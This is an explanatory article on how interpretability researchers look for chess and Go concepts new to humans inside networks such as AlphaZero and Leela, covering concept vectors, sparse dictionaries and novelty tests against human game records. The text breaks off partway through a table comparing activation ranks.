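# How researchers test whether a neural network's concept is new to humans

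## What it means for a network's concept to be new to humans

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers choose the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, but nobody chooses what they end up encoding. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network has learned. Most look for ideas that people already have. They might check whether a language model represents grammar, or whether an image classifier has something like a dog detector. A smaller group looks for ideas that people lack. The natural place to search is a network that does something better than any person can, and the fullest attempt so far used a network that plays chess.

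The contents of a neural network are unlabeled, so an unfamiliar pattern that a researcher finds inside one could be an idea that no human has had, a familiar idea in an odd form, a few familiar ideas combined, or a by-product of the tool used to find it.

### How AlphaZero learns chess

In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and chess programs, called engines, kept improving. For the next twenty years, they still evaluated positions using criteria chosen by people. Grandmasters and programmers listed what makes a position good, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, and gave each item a weight. The engine then searched millions of positions a second. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that began with random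 parameters and no chess knowledge beyond the rules.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move (the policy) and a single number that predicts the result (the value), where −1 means a loss, 0 a draw and 1 a win. The search simulates many continuations from the current position. At each step it favours moves that have a high probability under the policy, that have led to high values so far, and that it has not yet tried much. The search then produces new move probabilities, which are usually better than the network's original ones because they draw on positions further ahead.

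Training joins the two. The system plays whole games against itself, using the search to pick moves for both sides. Each position from those games then comes with two targets: the probabilities π that the search arrived at, and the final result z. The training procedure adjusts the parameters θ to make this quantity smaller:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term grows when the value v differs from the result, the second grows when the policy p differs from the search, and the third keeps the parameters from getting too large. A better network improves the search, which produces better targets for the network, and this cycle continues for 700,000 training steps.

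AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess engine of the time, after four hours of training. The finished version played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest, while examining about 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It can't have won by looking at more positions, which is a good reason to suspect that the network holds real chess knowledge. But strong play alone doesn't prove that a system has such knowledge. An endgame tablebase is a database, computed backwards from checkmate, that lists the result of every position with a handful of pieces. A program can play those endings perfectly by looking up the results, without any ideas about chess.

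AlphaZero is no longer the strongest chess engine. According to *PAWN* (2026), a study of how neural networks value the pieces, Stockfish regained first place in 2020 with its own learned evaluation, and the current version, Stockfish 18, has a rating of 3692. AlphaZero remains the better test case because it trained without human games, so it must have independently developed any human ideas it contains. Researchers would still need to examine the inside of a stronger engine. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) points out that an engine's evaluation shows which move it ranks highest but not the idea behind that choice.

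### Activations and concept vectors

AlphaZero's network computes in layers. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe a trunk of 20 blocks, each of which takes a list of numbers from the previous block and adds a correction to it. The list that a layer produces for one position is that layer's activation. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for new chess ideas in two layers. One of these was layer 19, where the list has 16,384 entries.

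A concept vector is another list of the same length. Multiplying it with an activation entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score for how far the activation points in the vector's direction. For example, if the lists had three entries instead of 16,384, the vector (1, 0, −1) would give the activation (3, 0, 1) a score of 2 and the activation (1, 4, 3) a score of −2. If the score is high whenever the player to move still has both bishops, and low otherwise, then the vector stands for what players call the bishop pair.

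McGrath and colleagues looked for vectors of this sort. They wrote 116 chess concepts as small functions (for the bishop pair, 1 if the player has it and 0 if not), took more from Stockfish's evaluation, and trained probes, simple models that predict a human-defined concept from activations. The probes could predict many of these concepts. But when the researchers broke the activations down into factors without using any labels, most of the factors in the later layers remained unexplained, and the question of novelty starts with those factors.

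All of this assumes that concepts are directions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of this assumption from a weak one. In the strong version, directions are the best representation for every concept, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of them, while in the weak version only some concepts work like this. The success of probes across many networks supports the weak version, but there is now substantial evidence against the strong one, including concepts spread over several interacting subspaces. Schut and colleagues accept that they may overlook concepts with a nonlinear form. If a search finds nothing new among the directions, the network may still have a new concept in a form that the search didn't measure.

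### What counts as a concept, and who has it

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge. It is *knowledge* because it is useful for some task, and a *unit* because it is minimal, with no irrelevant information. They test for both by asking whether the concept transfers, meaning that teaching it to another agent helps that agent with a task it has not seen. In their everyday example, someone who has grasped what a beak is can recognize beaks on birds they have never seen.

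In chess, researchers look for concepts that motivate a plan, meaning a sequence of moves, and not only for properties of a single position, such as the bishop pair. Barez and colleagues define a concept more loosely, as a distinct and reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description. Both definitions require a concept to recur. The chess definition also requires that it can be taught, but the student in the filtering stage is an earlier version of AlphaZero, so a concept could pass even if no human player could learn it.

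Schut and colleagues explain what would make such a concept new with a diagram of two overlapping circles, where M is what machines know and H is what humans know. The overlap, M∩H, includes the dozen most popular human openings, all of which Silver and colleagues showed AlphaZero found for itself during training. H−M is what only people know, and M−H, the target, is what only machines know. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) traces the diagram to Been Kim's 2022 ICLR keynote, *Beyond interpretability*, in which Kim argued for a language that would let people learn from AI.

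The standard example of M−H comes from Go. The program AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match with the champion Lee Sedol astonished Lee and the commentators. The move is a weaker example than its fame suggests, because a single move is not a concept in the sense just given. Hewitt and colleagues say only that AlphaGo *may* have had a general concept behind the move, and that nobody yet understands what it was.

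Placing an idea in the overlap between the circles requires judging that the machine's version and the human version are the same idea. Hewitt and colleagues expect that close inspection would show differences even where the two look alike. If any difference counted, the overlap would be empty and every machine concept would be new, even the bishop pair, so the word "new" would mean little. In practice, researchers have to accept a looser match and use a human baseline in place of H. The baseline may be game records, lists of concepts, annotations, networks trained to play like people, or a few experts, and a concept can be judged new only relative to the baseline used.

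A second ambiguity, between new knowledge and new uses of existing knowledge, matters more because it affects what the best-known result shows. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not possess. They set the first aside and, for simplicity, call both of the others superhuman knowledge. This is harmless for a coach, since a player who learns to use an old idea in a new place has still improved. But someone who wants to know whether the network has an idea that people lack needs to tell the two apart.

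In the first illustration, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 and starts to regroup on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep the advantage. Players have always known that pieces can be moved from one side of the board to the other, but people were surprised that AlphaZero chose to do it at this point.

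### Five verdicts on an unnamed feature

A feature here is a direction or unit that an unsupervised method has found but nobody has yet interpreted. It can turn out to be any of five things.

1. A known concept. The feature responds when the player has the bishop pair and at no other time. It had no name only because the method that found it attached none.

2. An unnamed mixture. Imagine a feature that responds when a player has the bishop pair *and* the enemy king has lost its pawn cover. Players have no single word for that, but a short rule over two ideas they do have rebuilds it.

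3. Known ideas applied in a new way. In one of the puzzles that Schut and colleagues extracted, AlphaZero puts a bishop on g5, where a black pawn chases it away by stepping to h6, and the bishop then drops back to e3. The grandmaster who tried the puzzle had wanted to go to e3 directly. The detour leaves a pawn on h6 that weakens Black's king, and this makes it possible for White to give up the queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. With the pawn on h6 White stands better after the sacrifice, and without it White is lost. Provoking a weakness is an old idea and so is sacrificing a queen.

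4. A new concept. A real case is hard to point to, so take an old idea and suppose it away. A player is in zugzwang when every legal move makes the position worse, so that passing would be best if the rules allowed it. If nobody had ever noticed that the duty to move can lose a game, a feature that responded to just those positions would match nothing on the players' list of ideas, and no short rule over material, space and king safety would rebuild it.

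5. An artefact. The search for vectors will sometimes return one that fits the single position it came from and no other. Schut and colleagues expected to find such vectors among their raw candidates. The numbers satisfy the mathematical conditions, but there is no reusable idea behind them.

The borders between these are not sharp. A long enough rule that combines enough known concepts could rebuild almost anything, so a mixture has to mean a rule of *limited* complexity. Even zugzwang takes only a sentence of ordinary words to explain once somebody has seen it. Schut and colleagues point out more generally that any description in language will resemble existing ideas, because words already have meanings, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) imagine such a term, "super_chess_37", in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*.

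The bishop puzzle is less settled than its place in the list suggests, because the same concept vector also picked out a quite different position. In that one, White plays a quiet queen move and later offers a pawn on b4, directly in front of White's king. Schut and colleagues admit that what the two positions have in common is perhaps not obvious. If they share an idea, it is neither the provoked weakness nor the queen sacrifice, and it might deserve the fourth verdict. The vector is closer to an artefact if the positions have nothing in common except that both moves are surprising. Schut and colleagues argue that an idea related to known ones can still count as novel when it belongs to particular arrangements of pieces with their own considerations. This fairly describes how chess knowledge grows, but it supports the third verdict better than the fourth.

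### Three ways for a concept to be absent

"Humans don't have this concept" can mean that no language has a word for it, that it has never shown up in anything people did, so no recorded game contains it, or that nobody grasps it, including the best experts. Comparing the concept with a list of named concepts addresses the first sense. Schut and colleagues' novelty score addresses the second by measuring how much better a concept vector can be reconstructed from AlphaZero's games than from human games. Addressing the third requires work with people, such as their study with four grandmasters.

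Zugzwang shows that people can have a concept without a word for it, and that their games may not reveal whether they understand it. German chess writers had the word by 1858 and English writers adopted it only in the twentieth century, but composers had been building endgame studies around the idea for centuries. A researcher checking an English glossary from 1850 would have wrongly concluded that the concept was new to players who were already winning games with it. Game records can also make a familiar concept look new. Strong players often resign when they see a zugzwang coming, so a collection of their games may contain few examples even though they all understand the idea. Records can also make players seem to understand a concept when they don't, because a beginner can stumble into a zugzwang and win without knowing why.

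The third sense includes both ideas that experts do not yet grasp and ideas that they could not grasp even with teaching. Schut and colleagues assume that some of M−H is teachable, and they chose champions as pupils because such players might just be able to learn it. A successful lesson would show that the idea can be learned, but not whether the pupil had lacked it beforehand or had only failed to think of it in that position.

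The tests are ordered roughly by the resources they require. Researchers extract candidate concepts without using labels, compare them with records of human play, try to rebuild those that remain from known concepts, and check whether networks that play like people also represent them. They consult experts last because experts' time is scarce. At every step, researchers' own categories can influence how they interpret a feature.

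## Extracting candidate concepts without human labels

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined. To look for anything else, researchers need a method that extracts directions from activations without a list of chess ideas. They have done this for chess networks in three ways: by comparing the line AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected, by splitting activations into a small number of parts, and by training a second network to rebuild activations from a large dictionary.

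### Comparing chosen and rejected lines of play

Schut and colleagues start from AlphaZero's search tree. After a search, it contains the line, or sequence of moves and replies, that AlphaZero rates best, along with many other lines that have lower values or fewer visits. They assume that AlphaZero chose the best line because of some concept. If that concept is a direction, the activations along the chosen line should score higher in that direction than those along a rejected line.

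Write z⁺ₜ for the activation after t moves of the chosen line, counting each player's moves separately, and z⁻ₜ for the activation after t moves of a rejected line. The task is to find the vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

Here ‖v‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the entries of v, ignoring their signs. Making this sum small implements the requirement that a concept be minimal, because it pushes most of the entries to exactly zero, so the result uses only a few of the 16,384 numbers in layer 19.

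As stated, the problem has a useless solution, a vector of zeros, which meets every condition and has the smallest possible norm. Another condition is needed to exclude it, for example that the chosen line must score at least 1 higher than the rejected line at every step. Suppose activations had three entries. At the first step, the chosen line has the activation (3, 1, 0) and the rejected line has (1, 1, 1). At the second step, they have (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The vector (0.5, 0, 0) scores the chosen line 1.5 against 0.5 at the first step and 1 against 0 at the second. The vector (0, −1, −1) also scores the chosen line 1 higher at both steps. The solver returns (0.5, 0, 0) because its norm is 0.5, while the other vector's is 2. Both vectors fit the evidence, though, and the smaller norm doesn't guarantee that (0.5, 0, 0) is the reason for AlphaZero's choice.

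Schut and colleagues distinguish active planning, which aims to get more of something, such as piece activity, from prophylactic planning, which aims to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. For prophylactic plans they reverse the inequality, so that the chosen line has to score lower. If v solves one version, −v solves the other with the same norm, so the calculation can't distinguish a plan that seeks safety from one that avoids danger. An analyst has to judge that from the positions.

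AlphaZero may also have picked arbitrarily between two equally good lines, in which case the pair contains no concept. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier and longer version of the same study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) report excluding such pairs by requiring the rejected line to be worse by at least 0.20 in estimated value, or by 10% in visits, or both. They used lines of 5 and 10 moves. Because the network's input shows the board from the side of the player to move, they also ran a version that uses only every second position, to find concepts that matter to one player.

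Many vectors v satisfy the inequalities from a single rejected line, so Schut and colleagues add more rejected lines. These branch off from the chosen line after one move, after two moves, and so on, stopping five moves before the end so that enough moves remain to compare. Each added line gives v more inequalities to satisfy, which reduces noise and makes v less likely to combine unrelated ideas.

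Five rejected lines of ten moves each would supply only about 50 inequalities, but the vector v has 16,384 unknown entries. With so many more unknowns than inequalities, some vector will nearly always satisfy them all, whether or not a reusable idea lies behind AlphaZero's choice. This is probably why some of the raw candidates apply to only one position.

The method also misses some concepts besides the nonlinear ones. It uses only the differences between lines, so it can't find a concept that is equally present in both, even if that concept is the most important thing about the position. The inequality has to hold at every step, which rules out a concept that gets worse before it gets better. In a queen sacrifice, for example, the chosen line immediately falls behind in material, so v can't represent material even if the plan ends by winning it all back. A single vector also has to account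 for the whole plan, although Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a plan may involve several concepts.

### Testing the method on labelled concepts

Schut and colleagues checked the optimisation on concepts that people had already labelled. Many of these are visible in a single position, so they replaced the two lines of play with two sets of positions, one with the concept and one without. The vector had to score every position in the first set at least as high as every position in the second. They found the vector using 80% of the positions and measured how often this ordering held on the other 20%.

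In layer 19, the inequalities held 99% of the time for the presence of a piece, such as a knight or a queen. The figure was 92% for the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of puzzles on 15 strategic themes. It was 76% for concepts from Stockfish's evaluation, including some that players use to judge a position, such as piece placement and open files. A random vector would satisfy about half of the inequalities, since −v succeeds wherever v fails, so 76% is about halfway between guessing and a perfect score. If an unknown concept is about as hard to capture as the Stockfish concepts, its vector will be a rough approximation.

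For the piece concepts, the method often needed as few as 10 positions to come close to the accuracy it reached with the full set. The few dozen inequalities that come with an unlabelled concept may therefore be enough.

A direction can carry information that the network never uses, so Schut and colleagues also tested whether their vectors affect play. They took the 100 puzzles for each strategic theme and pushed the activation z towards the vector for that theme:

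z′ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖ / ‖v‖)v

The number α sets how much of the original activation to replace, the ratio of lengths puts v on the same scale as z, and β adjusts the strength of the push. The researchers then ran the rest of the network and checked whether its top move was one of the listed solutions. Pushing could increase the number of correct moves, and the increase was largest for the vectors that had done best on the held-out positions. This suggests that held-out accuracy is a reasonable sign of quality, and it shows that the network uses at least some of these directions when it picks a move.

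The evidence is weaker for plans than for single positions. The only labelled set built from lines of play contained openings, where accuracy was 99% or higher, but openings are easy to tell apart because they lead to different pawn structures. There is no comparable figure for subtle plans in the middle of a game, which the unlabelled search is meant to find. Labelled tests also cannot measure how often the method returns a vector when there is no concept to find.

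### Splitting activations into parts

McGrath and colleagues used an older technique, non-negative matrix factorisation, which requires neither labels nor a search tree. The 16,384 numbers in a layer of AlphaZero consist of 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares. They can be written as a table Z with 64 rows and 256 columns, which the method approximates as a product of two smaller tables:

Z ≈ ΩF, where no entry of Ω or F is negative

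F has K rows, and each row is a factor, a pattern of 256 numbers. Ω has a row for each square and a column for each factor, and its entries give the amount of each factor on each square. If the factors were (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 0), a square with the numbers (2, 3, 4) would contain 2 of the first and 3 of the second. To find factors that recur, the researchers stack the tables for 10,000 positions vertically and choose Ω and F to minimize the squared difference between ΩF and the real activations. The same K factors are used for every square of every position.

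AlphaZero's activations are never negative, because each block ends by replacing negative numbers with zero. The factors are never negative either, so they cannot cancel each other out, and each one tends to stand for something present on the board. For each position, a factor gives a map of the board with a weight on every square. The researcher looks at many of these maps and tries to work out what they have in common.

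McGrath and colleagues could interpret several factors, but some in the later layers remained unexplained. For many human concepts, the accuracy of their probes rises quickly through the early layers and then levels off, typically after the tenth. They suggest that the later blocks are either selecting a move or computing features that are not on their list of concepts. The unexplained factors would be good candidates for new ideas if the later blocks compute unlisted features, but much less so if those blocks mostly select a move.

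The factorisation treats each position separately, so a ten-move plan can appear only through the traces it leaves in individual positions. A factor can't represent having less of something, because it has no negative entries. The researcher also has to pick the number of factors, K, which is smaller than 256. If the layer contains thousands of rare concepts, many of them will have to share a factor.

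### Learning a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder removes this limit on the number of parts. It is a small network that takes in an activation x and tries to output the same activation after passing it through a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. The encoder computes that list:

f(x) = ReLU(Wx + c)

W and c are adjustable parameters, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry fᵢ(x) is the strength of one feature. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up directions dᵢ, one for each feature, and a constant b:

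x̂ = f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ + b

In the basic version, training adjusts all of these parameters to reduce the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x))

The first part is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on active features. If λ is zero, nothing in training pushes the list to be sparse, and if λ is very large, the autoencoder switches every feature off. Every direction dᵢ has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without improving sparsity or changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

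With this penalty, only a few of the autoencoder's directions are active for any one input, though each direction can use all of the layer's numbers. The L1 norm in Schut and colleagues' convex method instead produces zeros within the vector, so the vector uses few of the layer's numbers.

A dictionary is hard to evaluate because nobody has a full list of what it should contain. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, addressed this by using networks that play chess and Othello, where the true state of the board is always available. They trained autoencoders on activations from after the sixth layer, where probes could already read many properties of the board accurately, so there were known properties to compare the features against. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level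 Chess-Playing Transformer*, credit this work with recovering properties such as piece locations to a high standard. A dictionary can therefore find concepts people already know without using labels, which is a minimum requirement for trusting it to find concepts they don't.

An ordinary autoencoder, like matrix factorisation, processes one activation at a time, so it doesn't account for plans. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, combined the dictionary with the comparison of lines that Schut and colleagues introduced. Poupart used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, and changed the dictionary's design to encourage features that differ between the activations of better and worse lines.

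### Half a million features in a Leela network

Lin and colleagues built dictionaries for every layer of BT4, a version of Leela that plays at grandmaster level without any search. BT4 is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It keeps a list of 1,024 numbers for each of the 64 squares. In each of its 15 layers, an attention module moves information between squares, and a second module, called an MLP, processes each square separately.

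They used a transcoder, which is closely related to an autoencoder. It predicts an MLP's output from its input, rather than rebuilding the activation it receives as an autoencoder does, so its features describe a step of the computation. Instead of using a sparsity penalty, it keeps the 30 strongest features on each square and sets the others to zero. A matching design called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention) does the same for attention and also shows which square the information came from. Each layer has 16,384 features of each kind, for a total of 491,520.

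Lin and colleagues list 21 of these features with a name and a written rule that a computer can check. A feature's precision is the share of its activations where the rule holds, and its recall is the share of cases covered by the rule in which the feature is active. Some examples:

| The feature is active on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| an opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| an opposing piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
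| a queen that can be exchanged | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| a rook or queen about to be lost because of a check | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| the square from which the predicted move starts | 88.0% | 1.7% |

That is about one feature in 23,000, but the list is only a selection, and writing and testing a rule takes work, so the rest are not necessarily mysterious. Lin and colleagues found that language models still struggle to describe the features reliably. Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored features from 1 to 5 for how consistently each one responded to the same thing. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and Lorsa features 3.73, against 2.05 for individual MLP neurons. Many features without a written rule therefore seem to have a recognisable pattern.

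The 21 features don't show how common interpretable features are, because the researchers chose ones they could interpret. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) took a fairer sample. Their network, Maia-3, predicts the moves that people of a given strength will play. They trained a transcoder with 8,192 features on two of its layers and annotated the first 20 features from each. The order of the features is arbitrary, so these 40 are close to a random sample. Monroe and colleagues describe them as highly interpretable, with many corresponding to forks, pins and other standard tactics. But 40 features are less than half a percent of the total, so the sample could easily miss a rare type of feature.

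Dictionaries also leave things out. Lin and colleagues report that theirs account for more than 60% of the variation in each module's output, so in the worst cases a substantial part of the computation could be outside the dictionary. The figures are lowest for attention in the middle layers. A concept that is hard to express as a sparse sum would probably be in the part left out, so a search of the dictionary would miss it.

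### Unlabelled, unexplained and new

A method that uses no human labels can still extract concepts that humans already know. One such method produced the knight detector in the table, which represents an idea familiar to every chess player.

Calling a feature "unexplained" describes what the analyst knows at the time. Monroe and colleagues found some features hard to interpret when they looked at the positions that activated them most. The same features became clear once the display showed which squares the activation was on.

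The unexplained factors in AlphaZero's later layers may include similar cases. In the last layer of BT4, Lin and colleagues found features that mark the square a predicted move starts from and the square it goes to. BT4 calculates a move's probability from exactly these two squares, so the features help produce its output. AlphaZero's network also outputs its moves square by square. A factor that marked the starting square of the coming move would baffle someone looking for a strategic idea, because it would be active on a pawn in one position and on a queen in the next.

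None of these methods uses information about what people know, so none can show that a feature is *new*. For example, Maia-3 is trained on human moves, so its features mostly reflect regularities in how people play, yet nearly all of its 8,192 features have no name.

A feature that humans can easily name may still play an unfamiliar role in the network. In one position that Lin and colleagues studied, White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. When they switched off a single feature on the square g2, which detects the player's own pawns with perfect precision and recall, the probability rose to 90.6%. They traced the effect to features concerned with defence. The pawn on g2 had led the network to overrate a more cautious move. A search limited to unfamiliar features would have missed this one.

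### How dictionary size and random seed change the features

A dictionary's features depend partly on choices that have nothing to do with chess, such as its size. Suppose that a network represents five kinds of fork and three phases of the game, each as a direction of length 1 at right angles to the others, and that every position contains one kind of fork in one phase. A dictionary with eight features can have one for each kind of fork and one for each phase. Two features are then active in every position, each with strength 1, so the sum in the penalty is 2. A dictionary with 15 features can have one for each combination, such as "knight fork in the endgame". It rebuilds the activations just as well with one active feature of strength √2, so the sum is about 1.41. The larger dictionary therefore has a lower loss, but no feature for knight forks in general.

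The network is the same in both cases, but an analyst with the small dictionary would report eight familiar ideas, while one with the large dictionary would report 15 narrower patterns, some of which might have no name in any chess book. Enlarging a dictionary can therefore produce features that look new but are combinations of old ideas.

Lin and colleagues' recall figures suggest that something like this happens in practice. The feature for the starting square of a move is right 88% of the time but covers only 1.7% of the cases. Covering all of them would take about 60 features with the same coverage. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall of some features to splitting, where a dictionary divides one human category among several narrower features. But all the figures come from dictionaries of a single size, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of size. A direct test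 would be to train dictionaries of several sizes on the same activations and compare their features.

The number of features is also a poor guide to the number of concepts because the same idea can appear in several layers. In the checkmate position, the queen can safely capture on h7 only because a bishop on d3 protects that square. Lin and colleagues found three separate features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that carry this information from d3 to h7. Cutting the connection in all three lowered the probability of the checkmate from 28.75% to 23.35%.

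The random seed, the number that determines a network's starting parameters, makes little difference to the convex method. A convex problem has no false low points where a solver could get stuck, so every starting point leads to the same minimum norm, although several vectors may tie for it. Autoencoders and matrix factorisation give no such guarantee. In the fork example, a dictionary with ten features could have one for each of the three phases, one for each of four kinds of fork, and three that combine the fifth kind with each phase. Any of the five kinds could be the one combined with the phases. If all the combinations are equally common, the five possible dictionaries have exactly the same loss, and the starting parameters can determine which one the training reaches.

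The chess network's random seed matters too. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times with the same procedure but different seeds, then compared the networks' replies to the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening. Black has two main replies, which many players today consider equally good: moving a knight to f6, known as the Berlin defence, or moving a pawn to a6. After a million training steps, each network strongly preferred one of the two. The four networks gave the knight move probabilities of 92.8%, 88.9%, 7.7% and 5.5%, and the last two gave the pawn move more than 85%.

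Differences in move preferences between AlphaZero runs are not differences in concepts, but they show that one run is not a reliable guide to what another will learn. A concept found in several independently trained networks is less likely to be an accident of one dictionary or training run, though a concept found in only one could still be a real idea that the others didn't need.

The positions used for training also influence which concepts researchers find. Lin and colleagues trained their dictionaries on games from Lichess, a website where people play chess against each other, as did Monroe and colleagues. An idea that only comes up in positions people never reach would barely appear in a network's activations on those games, however strong the network. Schut and colleagues avoided this problem by searching for concepts in AlphaZero's own games, in positions where two versions of AlphaZero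 disagreed about the best move.

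## Measuring novelty against records of human games

Chess and Go players have recorded millions of their games, so researchers can check whether something a machine does has appeared in human play. They can search the records for a sequence of moves, but checking a concept vector is harder because the records contain only moves. Schut and colleagues therefore ran human games through AlphaZero's network and compared the activations with those from AlphaZero's own games.

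### The first new move in a game of Go

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that Go professionals played between 1950 and 2021. In each game, they looked for the first move that made the sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the record. If an earlier game began with the same nine moves but none began with the same ten, the tenth move is the new one. They used the first 60 moves of each game and defined the Novelty Index as 60 minus the number of the new move. A new move at move 10 scores 50, and a higher index means that the players departed from earlier games sooner.

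The novelty index would fall over time if players' habits never changed, because each year adds more sequences for later games to match. It drifted down for decades, then rose sharply after superhuman Go programs arrived in 2016 and 2017. The analysis adjusts for differences between players, so a few new players who favor unusual moves can't explain the rise.

The new moves also got better. Shin and colleagues used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice. Before superhuman programs appeared, new moves were about 0.61 percentage points worse than familiar ones. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, leaving new moves about 0.09 points worse.

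A sequence of moves can be new without involving a new concept. More than half of the new moves came before move 10, and by move 21, 99% of openings no longer matched any recorded game. Go has so many possible games that anyone can play a new move, and the easiest way is to play a bad one. Players can also reach the same board by playing the same stones in a different order, which the index counts as a new sequence. And a player might follow a well-known sequence for a reason nobody had thought of, which the index would miss.

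Shin and colleagues also tested whether the professionals were only copying the programs. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, so they removed the new moves that matched and found that the index still rose. They then generated 600,000 AI moves and added them to the record, dated to just before the superhuman programs, so that a human move copied from one of these games would no longer count as new. The trend hardly changed.

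The second test is weaker than it looks, because 600,000 moves can cover only a small part of what professionals might have studied at home. Neither test rules out that players learned a general idea from a program and then used it in their own positions, which would make the games less reliable as a record of human ideas.

### Machine ideas in the human record

In Go, some of the borrowed ideas are well known. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, includes an interview with David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers. Silver explains that AlphaGo's 37th move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone. Players learn to use it on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo used it on the fifth. Silver says people now find such a move reasonable and that it is "part of Go knowledge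 now".

A later program, AlphaGo Zero, trained against itself for 40 days. In that time it discovered the joseki (standard patterns of play in the corners) that people had developed over many centuries. It then dropped some in favour of its own, which professionals have since studied and adopted.

A novelty result is ambiguous unless it states the cut-off date of the games used for comparison. Suppose a researcher finds one of these corner patterns in a Go network, and it appears in professional games up to 2021 but not in those up to 2015. The earlier cut-off is right for testing whether the network went beyond what people had worked out for themselves, while the later one is better for finding something that would be new to a professional today.

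Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, showed that the origin of an idea can be completely lost. Their 1,155 participants played a game in which they made ten moves through a network, and each link they followed added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept several early losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400, but people tend to avoid losses and rarely found it.

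The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. From the second generation on, players chose someone from the previous generation to learn from. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines that had learned the strategy by trial and error. Players knew that some of their possible teachers might be machines, but not which ones.

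In the 15 populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 populations with machines, players in the next generation learned it, and in nine it survived to the last generation, four generations after the machines. Between 30% and 50% of the human players in each later generation could describe the strategy in writing.

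Someone with data from only the last generation would have seen people using and explaining a good strategy, and would reasonably have called it human knowledge. They would need the populations without machines to see that people almost never find it on their own. Brinkmann and colleagues designed the game to be hard for people but not for machines, so their figures don't show how often this happens elsewhere. Chess and Go also have no comparable population of strong players who never saw a computer program.

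Chess also has no clean cut-off date before which human games are free of machine ideas. In Go, superhuman programs arrived within about two years, but chess players had been preparing with strong engines long before AlphaZero, so even games from 2015 contain machine ideas. AlphaZero then added its own ideas. Schut and colleagues mention *Game Changer*, a book that analyses the most striking of these in detail, and note that others have asked whether players are adopting them. The longer version of their study, subtitled *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), takes its labelled human positions from ChessBase's 2021 database but gives no source or end date for the human games in the novelty comparison. If those games also ran up to 2021, they could include more than three years of play by people who had studied AlphaZero.

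This contamination makes the test stricter, because the test would reject an idea that AlphaZero discovered and grandmasters then adopted, since it would look human. The opposite mistake, calling an old idea new, comes from the way the comparison works.

### Counting directions in the activations

Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and the same number from AlphaZero's games, and ran both sets through AlphaZero's network. For each layer, this gave one table of activations per set, with a row for each position and a column for each number in the layer. They compared the two tables' ranks.

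The rank of a table is the number of independent directions among its rows. For example, the rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) have rank 2 because the third row is the sum of the first two, so it adds no new direction.

| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Largest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
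| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

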